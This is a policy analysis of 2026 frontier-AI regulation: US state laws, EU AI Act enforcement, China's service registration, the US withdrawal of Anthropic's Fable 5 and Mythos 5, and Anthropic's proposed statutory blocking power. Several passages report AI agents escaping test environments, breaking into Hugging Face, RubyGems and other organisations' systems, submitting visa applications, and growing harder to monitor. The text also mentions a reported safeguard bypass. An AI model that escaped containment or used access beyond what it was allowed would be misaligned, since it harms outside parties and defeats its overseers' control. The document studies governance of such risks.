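The difference in reporting deadlines may matter more than the penalties. If a model has broken into another company's computers, the victim and the authorities need to know within days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies the 72-hour reporting rule as one of the state's main departures from California. According to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, Illinois developers must also alert law enforcement when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

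New York comes closest to requiring a licence. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. But the statement mostly gives the company's identity, contacts and owners, and the state does not approve or reject the model. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, about one minute's revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

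None of the three laws lets the state stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model if the developer truthfully discloses the danger. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a judge to block such a release.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes these laws and similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. Congress could still override all of these state measures.

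### The European Commission's powers

Since August 2026, the European Union has had the power to block AI models under a law written specifically for them. The American states have no equivalent power. The EU does not require a licence, so companies can release models without approval from the European Commission, the EU's executive.

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model and publish a summary of its training data, among other things. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model.

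The AI Act covers a much wider range of risks than the American laws. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and offensive hacking, but also harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

The Commission's AI Office does the supervising. It prefers to begin with informal talks, and the Act then gives it a series of stronger steps:

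1. **Ask for information.** Under European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can demand a provider's documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. **Evaluate the model.** European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface for software or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".
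3. **Require changes.** The Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties. It can also require measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU.
4. **Restrict, withdraw or recall the model.** This power is in the same article as the last one, Article 93.
5. **Fine the provider.** The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, that would be more than €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

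Article 93 sets a surprisingly loose condition for its strongest remedies, which are restriction, withdrawal and recall. The Commission can demand risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, according to the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 93*). The stronger remedies need only meet the general test of being "necessary and appropriate". In practice, the Commission would surely want an evaluation before using them against a large company.

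Although Article 93 says that the Commission may "request" these measures, a provider that refuses can be fined. The article sets no time limit on a restriction and no procedure for getting a model back on sale. Before the Commission requests measures, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often promise to change their behaviour to end an investigation.

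### Europe's first months of enforcement

Enforcement began on schedule on 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, but it did not change the date for general-purpose models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). More than 30 providers received them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that most were not yet in informal contact with the office.

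Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission sought more information, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming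 harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission has repeatedly used its power to demand information, but it has not publicly used its power to restrict or recall a model, and it has fined nobody under these rules. The EU's cybersecurity agency has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but Anthropic had offered the agency access to its Mythos model before the Commission could compel it.

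The AI Act may also not cover the incidents, because they happened during testing. The Act exempts some research and testing before a product reaches the market, and some lawyers think this exemption applies. The Commission disagrees, and told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a provider's duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told her that there was no clear consensus. He said the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market.

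The Commission has the better argument on the duty to manage risks, because that duty would do little good if it began only after a dangerous model had escaped. Gori's point is stronger on recalls, because taking a model off the European market does nothing if the company has never sold it there and still runs it on its own servers in California. A requirement to improve containment would help more. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested that regulators might restrict a model's internet access until its developer had fixed the fault. He also noted that a provider facing a restriction could say it had shut the model down and moved to another.

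Staffing may limit the Commission as much as the law does. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the team supervising general-purpose models should by itself have at least 160 people by 2030.

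The office also relies on companies to report incidents, a weakness that an American disclosure law would share. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed the report that the Act required, and outside researchers published an account of the attack in September.

### China's registration system

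China comes closest to a working licensing system for AI, though it licenses services offered to the public rather than models. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) treats the Chinese, European and American systems as products of different political and economic outlooks, and the political influence is plain in China's rules.

China's main rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which have been in force since August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this includes providers of ordinary chatbots. A company that develops a model without offering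 it to the Chinese public is exempt.

Chinese registration is much more demanding than the kind Altman suggested to the Senate. A company tests its own service and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials also test the service, and the national regulator makes the final decision. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August.

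In July 2024 an employee of one AI company told the *Financial Times* that officials had come to its offices to carry out the review. The company failed the first time and was not told clearly why. It consulted its peers, made changes and passed on the second attempt, months after it started. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services. It can order a provider that breaks the rules to correct the problem, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

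*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from 2024, lists 31 risks that companies have to test for. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert state power, harming the country's image or promoting separatism. Other risks include discrimination, breaches of privacy and stolen trade secrets.

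The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It needs another 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those sampled. A model could pass both tests by refusing to discuss politics, so a third set contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of them.

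These are precise, repeatable tests of the kind that *Certified Safe* called for in American licensing, but they mostly measure what a chatbot tells its users. Although the document's introduction warns companies about models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, none of the required tests measures those abilities. A model with dangerous abilities could therefore pass the review, and a harmless one could fail because of its account of Chinese history.

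China's experience shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services before release without stopping the industry, but it is much weaker evidence that such reviews prevent catastrophes.

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news outlet ifeng reported. Those standards could extend to training and internal use, which the 2023 measures do not cover.

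## How the US government came to control model releases in 2026

At the start of 2026, the federal government required less of AI developers than California did. President Trump had rescinded Biden's AI executive order on his first day back in office, and his administration then spent a year "systematically dismantling" Biden's safety work, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). By July, OpenAI was waiting for the administration's approval before releasing its newest model to the public.

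### Claude Mythos and the cancelled order

The change began in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software, and said it had found thousands of vulnerabilities. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the model could also work out how to exploit them, which cuts the time hackers need to launch an attack. The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

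By early May the White House was discussing an order to vet new models before release, but its advisers disagreed. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that economic and technology advisers feared a review would complicate releases, while national security officials feared a major cyberattack carried out with AI. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first without the power to block their commercial release, according to a New York Times report cited by Tom's Hardware.

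Around the same time, Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden's, called on Congress to mandate outside audits of developers' safety claims. This went further than Ball's 2025 proposal for voluntary private certification. Buchanan was also an outside adviser to Anthropic.

The companies had reasons to cooperate. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). People at leading AI companies told Axios that they wanted to get defensive tools to security teams quickly, and that working with the government might spare them "more draconian steps".

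The administration considered mandatory reviews and then dropped the idea, according to the Miami Herald. A later draft asked developers to submit models voluntarily 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign an order at a public ceremony in May but abruptly cancelled the ceremony, and for several days the order seemed to have been abandoned. Some observers attributed the cancellation to lobbying by Elon Musk and by David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI czar. On 2 June Trump privately signed a weaker version, which cut the 90 days to 30, as IAPP noted.

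### Executive Order 14409

Most of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns ordinary computer security. For example, it told agencies to strengthen their own networks and to set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry to check software flaws and coordinate fixes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

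Section 3, which covers new models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can hack. A model that scores above some threshold is a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models qualify.

The order's threshold depends on tested capability, unlike the FLOP thresholds in state laws. The benchmark is classified, so a developer cannot run it and has to ask the government whether its model is covered. The benchmark measures only hacking, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers.

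The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for giving the government access to covered models up to 30 days before their release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described this as up to 30 days before public release, but the public could wait longer because trusted partners may get the models first.

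Axios also reported that the order gave no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that had been testing models since the Biden administration. The three lead agencies only had to consult Commerce, through CAISI's parent agency, so intelligence and security officials would lead the work.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. In a statement quoted by IAPP, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry".

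The disclaimer prevents officials from treating Section 3 as a source of licensing power, but it does not stop them from using another law. Section 5 preserves all the authority that agencies already had and gives companies no right to enforce the order in court. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted two models with a licensing power it already had.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

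Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as being as capable as the Mythos models but meant for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees.

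The government could apply export controls to people inside the country because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Laboratories and chip companies are familiar with this rule and know who their engineers are, but an AI company with a very large public service generally doesn't know its users' citizenship. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described this as the only way to ensure compliance. The company's other models stayed available.

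The directive was poorly matched to a hacking risk because export law is meant to keep technology from foreigners, not criminals. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital's security team lost access. But the directive also restricted internal use, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security but named no specific concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic later said the method came from a report by Amazon researchers.

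Anthropic disputed how much the finding mattered. It said the reported method was a narrow bypass, which works only in particular circumstances, rather than a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch without finding a universal bypass. Anthropic also said the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws and gave users nothing they could not get from other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

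Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. It argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so withdrawing a model whenever someone found one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic relied instead on several layers of protection. It tried to make bypasses narrow or hard to find, monitored use, and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

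The objection about the standard is convincing, since no company had claimed perfect safeguards. The claim that the finding was minor is harder to assess because it rests on Anthropic's description of evidence that the government had shared only verbally and of a report that the company believed was behind the directive. Officials may also have reasonably feared that one narrow bypass would lead to others in a model already available to hundreds of millions of people. Even the Center for American Progress, a think tank very critical of Trump, has accepted that the action may have been legitimate.

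A legitimate order can include the reasons for it, as the FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX briefly did. Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models or to share them with foreigners in the United States, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic announced the decision on 1 July and said it would bring Fable 5 back gradually.

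The terms for Mythos 5 were narrower. According to MLex, Anthropic said the government had cleared it for release to US organisations. Lutnick's letter lifted the licence requirement from both models, so the limit to US organisations seems to have depended on some further understanding between the company and the government.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. The firm advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

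### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline. Instead it gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request, after showing officials its plans and what the models could do. Sam Altman called the change "bad news" in a public post and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. Both statements appear in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

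On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The delay had lasted twelve days.

OpenAI also made "significant changes" at the government's request before releasing Sol, a GPT-5.6 model, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Claims Journal. Like Anthropic, OpenAI thought the government's demands were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified.

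No published order required OpenAI to wait. The company could in principle have refused, but two weeks earlier the government had forced a competitor to switch off its best models.

### The unpublished testing framework

In early August, the agencies finished the framework required by the June order. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House confirmed it had met the deadline and was discussing next steps with the industry, but did not publish the document. The AI Now Institute said that only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, would see the details.

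The order itself gives the outline of the process:

1. While a model is still in development, its developer asks the government whether it is covered, and the NSA decides.
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for trade secrets and against theft.
3. The developer and the government choose trusted partners to receive the model early, so that they can prepare their defences.
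4. The developer releases the model more widely.

The order has no provision for disagreements. It gives the agencies no power to extend the 30 days or refuse a release, and it sets no deadline for moving from trusted partners to the public. GPT-5.6 came before the framework was complete. The government asked for a narrower launch and later agreed to a wider one.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says that outsiders still did not know in October which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. The last uncertainty could affect safety testing abroad, because Britain's institute helped test Fable 5 before its launch and the EU's cybersecurity agency also tests American models.

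Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information, but in early November it was still refusing to release any, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

The government has a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret. Published hacking tests could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on them. The procedure is secret too, but the government could publish who makes each decision, how long it may take and how a company can contest it without revealing anything about the tests.

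The administration also brought the testers closer to the White House. In November an Associated Press story, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026), reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It also described concerns about the centre's independence. An informal reporting line makes it harder to know whether a delay reflects the testers' findings or the wishes of the president's staff.

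### A regulator modelled on brokerage oversight

The companies' complaints about improvised decisions soon led to a proposal for a more regular process. On 20 July, Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering an independent body to vet models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the body would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it.

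FINRA is a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. The industry funds it, and the SEC supervises it but leaves most of the daily oversight of brokers to it. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong, and FINRA can fine or expel them. If a similar body for AI had the same powers, membership would work much like a licence.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan that month. Independent technical experts would review models, using tests developed with government agencies and national laboratories. The tests would cover biological threats as well as hacking, which would fill a gap in the June order. Industry would pay for the specialists and the computing power. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea.

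The companies would benefit from helping to set the standards and from more predictable decisions than in June. But a body funded by a handful of developers could become reluctant to refuse any of them. Bloomberg's sources could not yet say what tests the administration's version would use, who would fund it, or how far the SEC would oversee companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still privately held. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that these kinds of choices would decide whether such a regulator worked.

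The administration also had to consider competition with China. Days before the Bloomberg report, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a cheaper rival to the best American models, and AI-related shares fell. Officials hurried to give American developers more clarity. Sacks, who was still advising Trump, blamed the Chinese advance on America "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

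A draft executive order to create a self-regulatory body circulated inside the administration but stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In October, Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the head of a new federal task force could still allow the industry to set up such an organisation.

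### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It also includes protections against models getting into computer systems unintentionally, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests that summer.

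The same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Vice President Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, Robles reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

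Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). An incident at Anthropic prompted the group's first "action". A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*) that a model undergoing testing had submitted visa applications. By mid-October the SI Force had adopted a charter and told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

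The accord originally had no dates. The SI Force's leaders met the six companies on 3 December to set some, and the White House published the results that evening in a statement on X. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each company agreed to do:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety.
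- By the same date, announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment and "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post).

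These audits would start a year before those in Illinois, but the Illinois law has rules on auditors' independence and is backed by fines. The accord is nonbinding, as Semafor reported in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). It also sets no date for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

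### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that several government actions have together created a de facto licensing system, in which the government controls releases without a statute requiring a licence. The Center says the government now sets the standards for a model, helps choose who gets it early and decides when the public can have it, and that other developers can see from the treatment of Anthropic what might happen if they refuse. The administration calls its framework voluntary and can cite the disclaimer in its order.

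The two sides are partly describing different things. Anthropic faced a licence requirement for 18 days in June, as Lutnick's letter lifting it confirms. The requirement covered foreign nationals' access to two models, but in practice it closed the service to everyone. OpenAI received only a request. On a strict definition, the United States still does not license frontier models in general.

But the strict definition doesn't cover much of what happened to OpenAI. Altman's post shows that the company wanted to launch widely and did not, and the press described its eventual launch as allowed by the administration. Companies told reporters in May that they were cooperating to avoid harsher treatment, before the government had used export controls against any of them. Sacks, one of Trump's advisers, complained that the country was pushing for government approval of models.

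The evidence is better for those few weeks than for the rest of the year. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to let security teams use a powerful model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell how often the government has delayed or changed a release since July, or whether it has routinely approved everything.

An informal system can serve the same purpose as a licence while giving developers and the public fewer protections. A drug company that is denied approval can contest the decision, but a developer that agrees to a government request has little to challenge in court, even if the government could not lawfully have compelled it. The public has no assurance either, because officials are not obliged to test a model that its developer does not submit, or to act if a test goes badly.

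The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. A bill now before Congress would write much of current practice into law.

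## Anthropic's proposal for a blocking power limited by statute

Anthropic published the Advanced AI Framework, its plan for a statutory power to block AI models, on 10 June 2026. It had released Fable 5 the day before, and the government made it switch the model off on 12 June. The framework would let a federal agency fine developers, block the release of new models and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. It would also limit the grounds on which the agency could take any of these steps.

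Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described these ideas as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

### Why disclosure no longer seemed enough

A year earlier, Anthropic had asked governments only for disclosure laws, which would provide evidence for any stricter laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the change in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He began with two familiar problems in regulating anything new. Officials often lack the information to weigh its costs and benefits, and by the time its effects are clear, they may be hard to manage.

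Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic already believed AI might one day help people make biological weapons or behave dangerously on its own. But it did not know what form these dangers would take, so a law written then could easily have missed the real risks.

By June 2026, Amodei thought the evidence existed. Anthropic's summary of its proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that Claude Mythos Preview found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Amodei thought biological risks might soon follow, and that risks from autonomous AI might come not long after.

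This argument was strongest for hacking, where he could point to an existing model. On biological weapons and loss of control, he was still forecasting, much as he had been in 2024. The break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models that summer have since strengthened the case on loss of control.

Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which modern economies depend on but which can kill large numbers of people if companies design them badly. He wanted an AI regulator modelled on the FAA. Models would go through technical testing and audits, and the government could block or reverse a model's release if it failed them. He said later systems might be more like nuclear material and need stricter rules, but he did not want to write those rules yet.

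The comparison fits only part of what Anthropic proposed, because the framework has no equivalent of the FAA's certificate for a new design.

### Who and what the framework covers

Anthropic's (2026) framework would apply only to developers that build models using more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is the same as the European Union's. The spending test would cover a rich company that trains powerful models before it has much to sell.

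Only five companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) qualify today, according to *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. That largely answers the old objection that licensing would crush small firms. But a small firm would stay exempt even if better methods let it build a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capability may eventually make more sense, and that an agency should review the criteria at least once a year.

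The framework focuses on four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research and development. It includes the last because AI that speeds up research could make the other three worse. Testing under President Trump's June order, by contrast, covered only hacking. Anthropic says it chose risks that are severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. Its list omits chemical and nuclear weapons, which the European Commission includes.

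### From a developer's tests to government action

A developer would first test its models for each of the four risks and publish a summary of the results. Whenever it released a model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards, it would issue a system card, which describes the model's abilities, behaviour and test results. It would have 15 days to tell the agency about a serious safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights.

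At least every six months, the developer would also publish a risk report covering every model it offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses only internally. The report would explain which threats the company is tracking, how its models' abilities bear on them, and how much risk remains after safeguards. The developer could remove trade secrets and details that would endanger the public, but outsiders should still be able to reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the information. That standard is hard to meet for biological weapons, because the most persuasive evidence may be too dangerous to publish.

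Next, an independent evaluator would examine the developer's work. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, get access to the company's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review stating whether the analysis was rigorous, whether the redactions were justified and whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk. The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer. Companies would have to start using evaluators within six months of the law's enactment.

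The agency would read all these documents and look for any of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent enough or not qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

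If the agency found a violation, it could fine the developer for deploying models without adequately reducing their risks. It could also prohibit the developer from deploying any more covered models until it had corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could make the developer restrict the use of models already deployed.

The best idea in the framework is that most of the violations are procedural. Officials can tell whether an evaluator had three days or three months with a model far more easily than they can tell whether the model could help someone start an epidemic. They could block a company's next release because its evaluation was inadequate, without having to prove that any model was dangerous. As with licensing, the developer would then have to fix the problem before it could proceed with the release.

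The timing is much looser than under licensing, though. A developer would publish a system card when it deployed a model, and the evaluator would review risk reports that might appear only twice a year. The framework doesn't require a company to wait for the evaluator's verdict before releasing a model. The public could use a model for months before the first outside review found it dangerous. If the developer had published the weights, an order to block the model would then achieve very little.

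### Safeguards against overreach

Anthropic proposed three ways to keep the agency from abusing its power. The first is to require the agency to sue to obtain a remedy. It might be allowed to act provisionally against an imminent catastrophe, but the measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another possibility is to fast-track the agency's lawsuits.

The second safeguard would allow the agency to act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of risk. The third would require it to hold equally capable models to the same standards and to ignore anything unrelated to a model's evaluations or relevant abilities. A developer could challenge a remedy through fast judicial review.

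The remedies and safeguards are all options, and Anthropic said legislators could combine them as they chose. They might also begin with a lighter version and strengthen it later. Two politicians could therefore both support the framework but want very different laws. One might want an agency that could order a model off the market on its own authority, as the FAA can ground an aircraft, while the other might want one that could only sue for fines.

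The ban on acting on its own assessment would severely constrain the agency. If a developer and its evaluator both judged a model safe and government scientists disagreed, the agency could argue that the evaluator was unqualified or rushed, but it could not overrule the finding. Anthropic also hopes that the government will eventually be able to do the evaluators' job itself. The limit would then matter much less, because officials would write the assessment that allowed them to act.

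If all three safeguards had been in force when Fable 5 was withdrawn, the agency would have needed Anthropic or its evaluator to find that the reported bypass created a significant risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic thought the bypass was minor. The company could also have demanded the same treatment as competitors whose models, it said, gave users the same help. The safeguards would have protected Anthropic from an arbitrary order, but they would also have delayed the officials if they had been right about the danger.

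### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI published its own plan eight days before Anthropic did. OpenAI's plan also relied on outside evaluators, but they could not block a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The think tank called Anthropic's plan "a sharply different answer" to the question of who can stop a release.

OpenAI's scheme would be harder for a government to abuse, because a bad evaluation would not by itself block a model. But officials who feared a model would still have no formal way to stop it, and would probably keep making informal requests like the one that delayed GPT-5.6 later that month.

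The Institute for Security and Technology also pointed out that most of what OpenAI's plan needed did not yet exist, including the bodies that would assess models, and that policymakers would have to build much of it. Anthropic's plan has the same problem. The company admitted that no mature system of independent evaluation existed, and suggested several ways to create one. The government could set standards for evaluators and perhaps license them. Evaluators could be paid from public money or a common industry fund, so that they would not depend on the companies they assessed. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. These are good ideas, but six months is very little time to carry them out.

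### The October draft bill

By the autumn Anthropic had turned its framework into a draft bill and was showing it to members of Congress. Politico first reported this on 16 October, citing three people familiar with the effort, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

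Politico published the leaked draft with its story, and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) linked to a full copy. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft was last edited on 29 September, the day Anthropic signed its safety accord with Trump.

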